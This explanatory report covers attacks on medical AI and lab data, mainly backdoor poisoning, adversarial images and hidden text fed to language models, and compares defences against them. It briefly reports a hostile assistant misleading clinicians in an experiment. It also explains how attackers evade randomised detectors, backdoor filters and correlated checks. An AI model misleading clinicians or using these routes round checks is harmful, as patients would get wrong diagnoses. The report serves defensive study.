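Doctors have less reason to question a result that looks normal than one that looks alarming. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study said that every patient with an added tumour needed further treatment or a referral, and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Some of those steps could reveal that there was no tumour, but a patient whose tumour had been erased from the scan would go home without them.

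Earlier results can make a forged number more believable. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin was 9.2 yesterday and has fallen to 6.9 today because of internal bleeding, but somebody changes today's result to 9.1. A doctor who compares it with yesterday's value will conclude that the patient is stable.

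## Can the model itself be made harder to fool?

Developers can train an image classifier to resist small changes, but it then usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. They can also try to detect altered images or poisoned training data, though attackers who know how a detector works have often got past it. None of these defences can restore a blood sample that drip fluid has diluted.

### Training on the worst case

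During training, a program adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the most damaging version of each example that an attacker could make within a set limit:

minimise over θ: the average over all examples of [ the maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(y, f_θ(x + δ)) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the weights, f_θ is the classifier with those weights, and L is the loss. The attacker's change is δ, which can alter each pixel by at most ε. The maximum is the loss under the most harmful change, and the minimisation finds the weights that make that loss as small as possible. Calculating the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the training program approximates it by attacking the images during training, usually with projected gradient descent.

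The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows how this changes the weights. It gave a diseased scan a score of 1, and the sizes of its weights added up to 100, so an attack with ε at 0.02 could lower the score by 2, to −1. Suppose a different set of weights mostly ignores the background and gives the same scan a score of only 0.8. The sizes of these weights add up to 30, so the attack can lower the score by only 0.6, to 0.2. For a diseased scan, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the classifier's probability of disease.

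| | Score, unaltered | Loss, unaltered | Score, worst case | Loss, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.0 | 0.31 | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| Cautious weights | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training favours the original weights because their loss on the unaltered scan is lower, while adversarial training favours the cautious weights because the model still detects disease after the attack when it uses them. But with the cautious weights, the model ignores some useful evidence, so it is more likely to miss a faint tumour on an unaltered scan.

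Medical image classifiers do seem to rely on evidence of this fragile kind. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) slightly altered training images so that a classifier put each one in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that category. To a radiologist, the images would look unaltered and the labels random. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 82% of unaltered chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%, and 59% of unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see, so those patterns carry information about the diagnosis, even though an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change.

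Mouton and colleagues then tried adversarial training on five sets of small medical images, with ε at 4/255. Under a strong attack, the ordinarily trained classifiers classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones classified between 57% and 74% correctly. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans.

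A hospital would lose that accuracy every day, whether or not anyone attacked it. If all mistakes count equally, then on the figures for tissue images, adversarial training would reduce total mistakes only if attackers altered more than about 14 to 18% of the images. For a classifier that lost only two points, the threshold would be about 3%. Counting mistakes equally may understate the value of the defence, because an attacker chooses which patients to harm, but these thresholds are very high for a kind of attack that nobody had documented in health care by 2019.

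A better reason to use adversarial training may be that it helps classifiers cope with degraded images. When Mouton and colleagues blurred or compressed the test images, or added noise, the adversarially trained classifiers did better than the ordinary ones on four of the five sets. On the retinal scans, accuracy was 61% instead of 28%. However, they had not trained the ordinary classifiers on such images, a simpler remedy that might have closed much of the gap.

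Other medical studies also report a loss of ordinary accuracy, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes this loss as usual. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that adversarial training cut successful evasion attacks on a skin-lesion classifier by 58% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 12%. These figures deserve little weight because their experiment used a data-poisoning tool, not an evasion attack.

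### X-rays altered by an image generator

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the kind of change used in training, but an attacker can choose another kind. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, which generates images from noise. The software adds noise to a real X-ray and has the model reconstruct it using a short text prompt. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The attack sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, and the changes can look like natural variation between X-rays.

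The attack requires white-box access to the classifier. Pal and colleagues used it on research classifiers of three standard designs, then tested several defences. The undefended scores in the defence test match those of their EfficientNet classifier, which screens for 15 chest conditions. The table gives this classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. Its AUROC was 0.7989 on unaltered images, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

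| Defence | Projected gradient descent | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4959 | 0.4441 |
| Blurring the image | 0.5118 | 0.4578 |
| JPEG compression | 0.5329 | 0.4646 |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 0.5769 | 0.4937 |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 0.5985 | 0.5362 |

Even with the best defence, the classifier did little better than guessing on images from the diffusion attack. Adversarial training recovered about a quarter of the AUROC lost to this attack. It recovered only about a third of the AUROC lost to projected gradient descent, an older attack that it should have been well suited to counter. The novelty of the diffusion attack therefore explains only part of the failure.

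The training method may explain more. Pal and colleagues describe adding altered images to the training set and retraining the classifier. In the formula above, the worst change depends on the current weights, so the program has to recalculate it as training updates the weights. A classifier that has learned to resist one fixed batch of altered images may still fail on new ones. A simple form of adversarial training was therefore inadequate here, but a fuller version might do better.

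It is also unclear whether the altered X-rays still showed the same disease. Clinical assessment found a changed diagnosis in 4.1% of the altered images for the simpler task, detecting a partly collapsed lung, but in 26.2% for the 15-condition task, on which the defences were tested. If the attack changed what an X-ray showed, the classifier's new answer may have been partly right, but the AUROC is still calculated against the original label. Pal and colleagues call the clinical assessment an initial one and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

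### Detecting altered images

A hospital could leave its classifier as it is and screen the images for tampering. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes such a method. The program runs the classifier on an image, adds a little random noise, and runs it again. An unaltered image should get nearly the same score both times. In an attacked image, the noise disrupts the attacker's calculated changes, so the score moves back towards what it was before the attack. The program repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median shift is more than twice the standard deviation of the shifts in unaltered images.

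The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, using three networks and four kinds of attack. On average, it detected 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the unaltered ones. Detection ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, depending on the attack, the network and the type of image.

These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses. In one chest X-ray test that included the failures, detection fell to 86.1%. False alarms matter more in practice. If 10 of a hospital's 100,000 scans were altered, the program would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 3,000 genuine scans.

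The attacks in the test were also weak, because they stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. That would leave many images only just past the threshold, where a small disturbance could change the answer back. An attacker has no reason to stop there. Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers, for example, misclassified the altered images with an average confidence of 100%. In the linear example, an attack that lowers the score from 1 to −1 would easily evade this detector, because the detector's random noise would typically move the score by only about 0.03.

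Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska nevertheless conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method. They argue that an attack that resists noise is hard to make, but they did not try to make one. They concede that large patches would get past the detector, but expect people to notice those in an X-ray.

Their argument about noise was already out of date. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard technique for attacking systems that use randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many random versions of an image instead of calculating it for just one. The resulting change works on most of the noisy copies, so adding more noise no longer reveals it. Only an experiment could show whether this technique would fail against a particular detector or require a more visible change.

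Such claims have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten published detection methods against attackers who knew which one they faced. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple sets of images.

By 2020, researchers had become more careful. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen new defences, nearly all of which had come with some test against adaptive attacks. They still got past all thirteen, and most of the defences added no protection. The attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those the developers had tried. The teams behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

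Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't prove that every defence would fail. But one of the thirteen, a 2019 detector called *The Odds are Odd*, also added random noise to an input and measured how the classifier's scores changed. The 94.8% figure is therefore best read as the detection rate for attackers who don't know about the detector.

### A guarantee within a radius

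Randomised smoothing avoids this contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and reports the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this answer can withstand. With two possible answers, the radius is

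R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the same answer on 90% of noisy copies. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of size d lowers the 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/0.25), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A change of 0.2 lowers it to 68%, so the majority answer stays the same. A change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, and beyond that the majority may switch. Every other classifier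 that starts at 90% does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for a neural network of any design.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. On a scan of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a size of 0.32 could change one pixel by 0.32 or all 10,000 by 0.0032 each. A change of 0.0032 is less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. The attack on the linear classifier, which changed every pixel by 0.02, had a size of 2, more than six times the radius of 0.32.

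In practice, the program can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so it uses a cautious lower limit. If the classifier reports disease on 900 of 1,000 copies, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.28.

Adding more noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could prove that their classifier was right within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several later studies that found this trade-off inherent in the method. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to programs that outline structures in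 medical images, which is a different task from diagnosis.

The proof shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the classifier overlooks a tumour on nearly every noisy copy, its answer of "healthy" gets a large radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which exploits this by making changes that are larger than the radius but still invisible to people. The altered image gets a wrong answer and a valid-looking certificate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers changes within the radius.

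A certificate is also computed for a classifier that has already been trained, so it offers no protection from poisoning. If a backdoor makes the classifier label an image "healthy" whenever a white square appears in the corner, that label can still be stable under small changes to the image. Adding a white square of three by three pixels to a black background is a change of size 3, far outside the radius the certificate covers. Hidden text can also be a change much larger than the radius, and it calls for other remedies.

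A large radius can even be harmful when a specimen is contaminated. In the blood count from the start of this report, drip fluid lowered the haemoglobin from 9.2 to 6.9, the white-cell count from 8.0 to 6.0 and the platelet count from 240 to 180. If the three scales run from 0 to 20, 0 to 20 and 0 to 600, the total change has a size of 0.18. A contamination classifier proven to answer "clean" everywhere within a radius of 0.32 around the true values would have to call the diluted sample clean too. Unlike small changes to thousands of pixels, which rarely mean anything, small changes to three blood values may be the only sign of contamination.

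### Finding poisoned training data

Developers can protect against poisoning by searching the training data for suspicious examples before they use the classifier. A backdoored network's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer, often differ between images with the trigger and other images with the same label. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) tested two established ways of using this difference, as well as a combined score.

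Activation clustering splits the images under each label into two groups by the similarity of their activations. It flags the smaller group as poisoned, but Tamang's version does so only if that group contains at most 35% of the label's images. Without this limit, it would flag some images under every label, because it always produces two groups. The spectral method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ranks the images by their squared distance from the average along that direction.

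Tamang put a small white square on some training images and relabelled them. One test used 4,708 small chest X-rays, with the altered ones labelled "normal". The other used the 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs in ten equally sized categories.

| | Share of training images poisoned | Backdoor success rate | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | AUROC of spectral ranking |
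|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| Everyday photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

In the chest X-ray test, about 47 poisoned images were enough to make nearly every pneumonia image with the square pass as normal. Clustering found almost all of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged none when the data were clean.

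When 10% of the photographs were poisoned, both methods and the combined score failed completely. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because the target category held 5,000 poisoned photographs and 5,000 genuine ones, so neither group was below the 35% limit. The spectral method probably failed because the groups were equal in size. If two equal groups lie on opposite sides of the average, their squared distances from it are about the same, so the ranking can't separate them.

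The medical result may therefore reflect the number of poisoned images more than anything specific to X-rays. Roughly a quarter of the chest X-rays were normal, so by the same arithmetic an attacker would exceed the limit by poisoning about 14% of the training set. Corrupting that much data unnoticed would be hard, but an insider at a small laboratory might manage it. A subtler trigger might also evade both methods with fewer poisoned images. Tamang mentions earlier work on medical images in which the trigger was spread through the image's frequencies, but tested only the white square. An independent test would also help, since Tamang developed the combined method and the software.

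Both methods need the whole training set and access to the network's activations. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually has neither, and in federated learning the central server never receives the training images.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes some alternatives. One is to test the finished model with "universal litmus patterns", which are specially calculated images. The model's responses to them indicate whether it has a backdoor. The tester doesn't need the training data, but the test may miss a backdoor that differs from those used to design it. Another alternative, anti-backdoor learning, changes how the model is trained. Networks tend to learn a simple trigger faster than real signs of disease, so the program sets aside examples the network learns unusually early and later trains it to forget them. In a medical training set,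 some of those examples could be easy cases rather than poisoned ones.

### Checking a language model's statements

Another program can compare a language model's statements with known facts. Alber and colleagues, who trained models on false medical articles, tested such a check in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program can flag any link in the model's text that the graph doesn't support. According to NYU Langone, the check works in nearly real time on ordinary computers and with any language model.

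In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm. That share would be higher in a hospital if harmful statements were rarer there than in the simulation.

The check has an advantage over standard medical benchmarks, which the poisoned models passed, because it examines what the model writes. But it can only compare a statement with what the graph contains, and a new treatment may be missing from the graph. A statement that is true in general may also be dangerous for a particular patient. For example, a graph can confirm that a drug prevents blood clots without showing that this patient is bleeding. The check would also miss omissions. If hidden text makes a model leave a kidney tumour out of a summary,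 every remaining sentence can be true.

The graph can also be wrong. Developers often build such graphs from medical literature, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigated whether someone could corrupt them with machine-written text. A false link in the graph would let the matching false statement pass, much as a mislabelled sequence in a reference database can make bacterial DNA pass as human.

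### The defences compared

| Defence | Attack addressed | Medical evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small changes to an image | 57–74% accuracy under attack on five sets of small images, compared with almost zero | Loses 2–12 points on unaltered images; a simple version left AUROC at 0.54 under the diffusion attack |
| Noise-based detection | Small calculated changes to an image | Detected 94.8% of successful attacks on three kinds of image, with 3.0% false alarms | Not tested against adaptive attacks, which defeated earlier detectors |
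| Randomised smoothing | Any change smaller than the proven radius | Applied to marking out structures in medical images | Can certify a wrong answer; doesn't cover larger changes, poisoning or contaminated specimens |
| Filtering of training data | Backdoors | Clustering flagged at least 99.5% of poisoned chest X-rays with a simple trigger | Flagged no poisoned photographs when they made up half of a category |
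| Litmus patterns | Backdoors in a finished model | No medical test in the studies discussed | May miss unfamiliar kinds of backdoor |
| Knowledge-graph check | False medical statements by a language model | Caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation | About one flag in five was false; misses omissions and depends on the graph |

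## What can a laboratory or hospital check outside the model?

A laboratory can catch many contaminated samples by drawing the blood again or running a different kind of test, and a hospital can detect changes to its files with digital signatures. Each safeguard covers only part of the path from the patient to the report. For example, a valid signature on a blood result shows that nobody has changed the number since the analyser signed it, but the tube may still have contained drip fluid.

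### Drawing and labelling the specimen

The most disputed rule for preventing contamination during blood collection concerns the order in which staff fill the tubes. Some tubes contain EDTA, an additive that stops blood from clotting and often comes as a potassium salt. If a little of it gets into the next tube, the measured potassium rises and the calcium falls, so a dangerously low potassium could look normal. Guidelines therefore tell staff to fill the EDTA tube near the end.

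*The Order of Draw during Blood Collection* (Bazzano, Galazzi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 11 studies of this rule. Seven found that the order made a negligible difference, and four supported the rule. The review attributes the disagreement to equipment. In an open system, staff draw blood into a syringe and then fill the tubes, so the needle can carry additive from one tube to the next. In a closed system, blood flows directly into each tube, and the review concludes that the order then hardly matters.

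The evidence for closed systems is limited, because two of the studies had only 10 and 11 volunteers. If one draw in ten caused contamination, a study of 11 people would have a 31% chance of finding none. *Order of draw of blood samples affect potassium results without K-EDTA contamination* also cites reports of EDTA contamination with both kinds of system. Following the order takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to keep the rule for both.

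Other rules are meant to ensure that the blood comes from the right patient. Staff should ask patients to say who they are, check at least two identifiers, and label the tubes in the patient's presence. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites an observational study in which staff broke identification guidelines in up to 16% of cases. *Preanalytical Phase Errors* reports an identification error rate of 78% from observing 73 nurses at one centre.

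A laboratory can enforce some of these rules by refusing badly labelled tubes. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* describes a hospital that stopped letting staff relabel tubes, except for specimens they could not collect again, such as spinal fluid. This policy catches a missing label or one that doesn't match the request form. It misses "wrong blood in tube", where the label matches the form but the blood is someone else's. It would also miss a correctly labelled sample that somebody diluted on purpose.

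### Testing again

Drawing a second sample from the other arm can reveal contamination in the first. In *Hyperkalemia or Not?*, an emergency department study, about a third of high potassium results appeared to be false, mainly because damaged blood cells had leaked potassium into the sample. However, a patient's potassium can change between draws, and sometimes the second result is the wrong one.

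Doctors are more likely to order a repeat when a result surprises them, so repeating the test works better for false alarms than for contaminated samples with normal-looking values. A second tube from the same draw is a poor substitute for a new draw, since most of the chemistry tubes paired with diluted counts in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* were contaminated too.

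Comparing a result with the patient's earlier ones can reveal that the tube contains someone else's blood, an error known as "wrong blood in tube". *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a test in which researchers swapped half of the samples between patients. Eight machine-learning models classified 86.5% to 92.1% of the samples correctly, compared with 77.8% for 50 laboratory professionals.

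Real mix-ups are much rarer, so most flags can be false alarms. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a simulation with a realistically low rate of mix-ups, in which 1% to 67% of flags were correct, depending on the threshold. Another team ran its model on live results and it flagged 217 samples. The team reviewed the records of 23 patients and found a medical explanation, such as dialysis, for most of the changes. It argued that staff would still have fewer samples to review with the model than with the laboratory's usual comparison.

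Like any delta check, this one can't help with a patient's first test or expose a forged number close to the previous result.

A laboratory can use a second test, based on a different principle, to look for the contaminant itself. One study reviewed by Bazzano and colleagues used routine screening and found EDTA in 9 of 289 samples with high potassium (3%). Another measured EDTA directly and found it in 28 of 117 (24%). Differences between the hospitals may partly explain the gap, since a third study also measured EDTA directly, at several centres, and found it in only 4.1%. But according to *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia*, direct measurement is the only way to recognise mild contamination. It can detect both accidental and deliberate contamination, but only by the substance being measured.

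### How much a second check adds

Suppose one check misses 60% of contaminated samples and another misses 30%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of contaminated samples get past both. But if the first check misses every sample that the second one misses, 30% get past both, and the first catches no contaminated samples that the second doesn't already catch.

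The two checks' errors are often not independent because some samples are hard for both. In this invented example, half of the contaminated samples are only mildly diluted.

| | Missed by first check | Missed by second check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly diluted | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Heavily diluted | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| All contaminated samples | 60% | 30% | 25.5% |

Errors are independent within each group, but overall the two checks together miss 25.5%, more than the 18% expected if errors were independent across all samples. An attacker who knew this could dilute every sample mildly and get about half of them past both checks. Error rates measured on accidental contamination can therefore understate how often an attacker would get past both checks.

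Checks that share a source of error can also fail together. Two analysers that test the same diluted tube will both report low values. Two programs that use the same faulty reference database can make the same wrong identification, and two products from one supplier may contain the same backdoor. Building a model in-house doesn't necessarily solve this, because hospitals often start from someone else's pretrained model, as Abtahi and colleagues point out.

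A person and a program may make different errors. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a neural network that checked 3,829 samples alongside laboratory specialists. When specialists later reviewed the disagreements without time pressure, they found 127 invalid results that the network had caught and their colleagues had accepted. With the labels corrected after this review, the network's sensitivity was 91%. That figure is probably too high, because the review did not cover invalid results that both the network and the specialists had accepted.

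According to *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, another verification program used in a working laboratory passed 88% of reports automatically, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and cut the median time to a result from 89 to 68 minutes.

### Controls for DNA sequencing

A laboratory that looks for microbes by sequencing can run a blank control, which goes through the same steps as a specimen but contains none of the patient's material. If bacterial DNA appears in the blank, it came from the laboratory or its chemicals. A blank can't reveal bacteria that got into a tumour sample during surgery, or a contaminant that somebody added to only one specimen.

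Laboratories have to compare the number of reads in a blank with the number in the specimen. Suppose a blank yields 50 reads from a bacterium and a specimen yields 60. The bacterium could easily have come from the laboratory. If the specimen yields 5,000 reads, that explanation is less likely. A program that deletes every species found in a blank would discard both results, and could report an infected specimen as clean.

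A laboratory can add a known amount of a microbe to part of the specimen to check whether the test would have detected it. Adding *Mycoplasma*, for example, could reveal that the software was discarding the bacterium's reads as human. Adding a different bacterium would not reveal this, because the software would keep its reads.

Strutt, Natarajan and colleagues used both kinds of control in *Machine learning-based detection of adventitious microbes in T-cell therapy cultures* (2023). T-cell therapies are made from living immune cells, and standard sterility tests for them can take 7 to 14 days. The researchers added known microbes to T-cell cultures, sequenced selected stretches of microbial DNA, and removed reads that came from the human cells. They then trained classifiers on the output of two programs that identify DNA. The table shows how often the final result was correct. A colony-forming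 unit (CFU) is roughly one microbe able to grow.

| | Centrifuge | HS-BLASTn |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated controls called sterile | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Samples with 10 CFU per millilitre called contaminated | 64.2% | 83.9% |
| Samples with 100 CFU per millilitre called contaminated | 77.3% | 96.0% |

Some of the remaining verdicts were uncertain and others were wrong. Even with the better program, a quarter of the uncontaminated controls did not get a clear "sterile" verdict, which would be a serious problem for a treatment made for a single patient who may not be able to wait.

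Strutt and colleagues propose growing cultures alongside the sequencing as a slower second check. The two methods have different weaknesses. One bacterium the team used was hard to detect by sequencing but grew overnight, while another took five days to grow. But both methods test material from the same small sample, so they would miss any microbe absent from it.

Catching a microbial sequence filed under the wrong microbe requires comparing it with trusted genomes of related species, from a database that has not copied the same error. Checking human and microbial reference genomes for each other's DNA would not reveal this kind of mislabelling.

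### Signatures, logs and provenance

A digital signature is a stronger version of the stored hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed. An attacker who can replace an image may also be able to replace its hash. To prevent this, the scanner signs the hash with a secret key, and other computers check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered image.

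Signatures would reveal that someone had added a tumour to a scan or removed one as it travelled through a hospital's network, if the scanner signs the scan first and the receiving software rejects unsigned files. They do not help if someone holds a patch in front of the camera, controls the scanner or steals its key. Compressing or converting an image breaks its signature, so the program that does this must sign the new file, which gives an attacker another target. For training data, the signature must also cover the label, or flipping the label would leave the signature valid. Finlayson and colleagues did not report a hospital trial of their proposal.

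An access log records who opened or changed a file. It can identify a technician who retyped a haemoglobin value, if the technician used their own account and somebody reads the log. But a fraudulent edit and an honest workaround can look the same in the log. The log is also less useful against an administrator who can edit it, unless the hospital keeps a copy that the administrator can't change.

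Provenance is the record of where a sample or data item came from and who changed it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends that developers who train a model on patients' notes record which systems and periods the notes came from, and that suppliers who adapt a model document every change. Such records would help a hospital recognise an altered copy of a public dataset and find every model trained on data that later proved false, as researchers had to do with the faulty microbiome tables.

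A record with accurate provenance can still contain false information. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that an attacker would pay 200 to 500 people a total of $20,000 to $200,000 over 12 to 18 months to visit as patients and give scripted histories. The resulting records would correctly show that real staff had recorded real visits.

The life-cycle framework also limits what a language model may do. Hospital software would check each user's identity, limit the number of requests, screen the input, and ask a clinician to approve important actions. For example, a model could draft changes to a patient's medication list but not make them. The request limit is meant to prevent overload. It would also slow black-box attacks that need many submissions, but not transfer attacks. The framework is a proposal without measured results, and its last step, approval, relies on clinicians, whom a hostile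 assistant often misled in the neurocritical care experiment.

### Monitoring and returning to an earlier model

Laboratories can monitor the average of many patients' results to detect a badly calibrated instrument. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a study in which researchers added artificial errors to the results of five chemistry tests. A machine-learning method detected the smallest errors that mattered clinically after an average of 8 to 22 patient samples, while traditional averages needed from 50 to more than 1,000. Such monitoring could also catch an attacker who shifted every result, but it would normally miss a single contaminated tube or retyped number. A change in the mix of patients can cause false alarms.

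Monitoring a classifier's error rate is harder because false negatives go unnoticed unless someone rechecks the samples. In the invented table of 1,000 blood counts at the start of this report, 10 of the 941 samples reported as clean were contaminated. If the laboratory thoroughly rechecked 100 of those 941 at random, it would expect to find only about one contaminated sample.

Separate error rates for each group of patients can reveal poisoning that an overall rate hides, but each group often has few samples. Suppose a classifier normally catches 80% of contaminated samples, and the laboratory confirms five contaminated samples from children each quarter. Three or more misses would happen by chance in about 6% of quarters. If the laboratory treated that many misses as an alarm and monitored ten groups of this size, chance alone would cause at least one alarm in about 45% of quarters. Waiting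 for a year's data would make the results much more reliable, but a poisoned classifier could harm patients in the meantime.

The people who check the answers should make their own judgement before they see the classifier's result. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a clinical system that had influenced human classifications. Developers then used those classifications to retrain the system, which affected how accurate the updated version appeared to be. A poisoned classifier could similarly appear more accurate than it is if staff accepted its misses and their decisions were used as the correct answers in the next test.

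If monitoring reveals a fault, the hospital may be able to return to an earlier version of the model, provided it has kept that version, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. It also needs a record of which version produced each report, because switching back does not correct results that doctors have already received. Switching back helps when a recent update caused the fault, but not when the backdoor was already in the earlier version or the fault is in a reference database that both versions use. The supplier of a commercial language model may change or withdraw the old version without the hospital's agreement.

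### Comparing different models

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models at once and looking for patterns in their disagreements. Their framework, MEDLEY, would compare models from different suppliers with each other and with their own earlier versions. It would show staff both the majority answer and the dissenting ones instead of combining them into one.

Even expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5% of cases, according to Abtahi and colleagues, so investigating every disagreement would be impractical. MEDLEY would instead measure the normal level of disagreement and look for unusual increases, such as a sudden rise among patients of one demographic group.

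Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of the 5,000 scans from such a group each year, or 200 scans. This number would typically vary by about 14 by chance. If poisoning made one model miss 50 extra cancers that the others found, the total would rise to 250, which would stand out. A backdoor that affected only five scans with an unusual mark would raise the total to 205, which is within the normal variation and would go unnoticed.

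The framework also depends on the models failing independently. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if all the models agree with each other but differ from their earlier versions, the change is probably legitimate, such as an improvement in medical knowledge. But an attacker who poisoned a public dataset used by every supplier could produce the same pattern. Models from different suppliers can also fail together when the attack is on the input, as in the thalidomide experiment, where hidden text misled models from three companies.

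Abtahi and colleagues label all their MEDLEY configurations "unvalidated". They have not measured the computing cost, the number of alerts or the share that would be false. Some evidence suggests that combining models reduces ordinary errors. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* includes a laboratory study in which three models each missed 2.7% of invalid results, and averaging their scores reduced this to 0.4%. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the three models for their performance on the same test data, which would make the result look better than it is. They also didn't test the models against poisoning.

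### Does privacy law get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. To find the paid patients in their scenario, a health system would have to compare visits across many people. They say most institutions avoid such large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. They also read the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as requiring explicit consent for automated analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

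Yet they acknowledge that both laws allow the use of patient data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the obstacles as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. This supports a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that privacy rules substantially delay detection. Extra paperwork and caution may well cause delays, but the paper does not measure them.

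Several of the safeguards require little or no sharing of patient records. A hospital can check signatures and calculate its own error rates, and a group of hospitals could compare how many times models disagree without exchanging scans. Even totals need care, because a count of one in a small group may identify a patient.

Restrictions on searching for suspicious patients also protect genuine ones. Suppose 500 of a health system's million patients are impostors, and a search catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The search would flag 450 impostors and about 10,000 genuine patients. The health system could leave all the flagged records out of its training data without questioning anyone or changing their care. But if the search flagged one group of patients more often than others, the classifier would have fewer examples of that group to learn from.

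## What do regulators require?

Companies that sell medical software in the United States or the European Union must manage cybersecurity risks, but no rule in force in December 2026 specifically requires them to test the software against data poisoning or evasion attacks. The FDA's guidance on these attacks was still a draft in October. The EU's AI Act has binding provisions that name both, but they do not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

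### Binding duties in the United States

In December 2022, Congress added a cybersecurity section, 524B, to the law on medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the section applies to any device that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. An X-ray classifier that runs in the cloud would qualify, but a laboratory analyser that can't connect to the internet would not.

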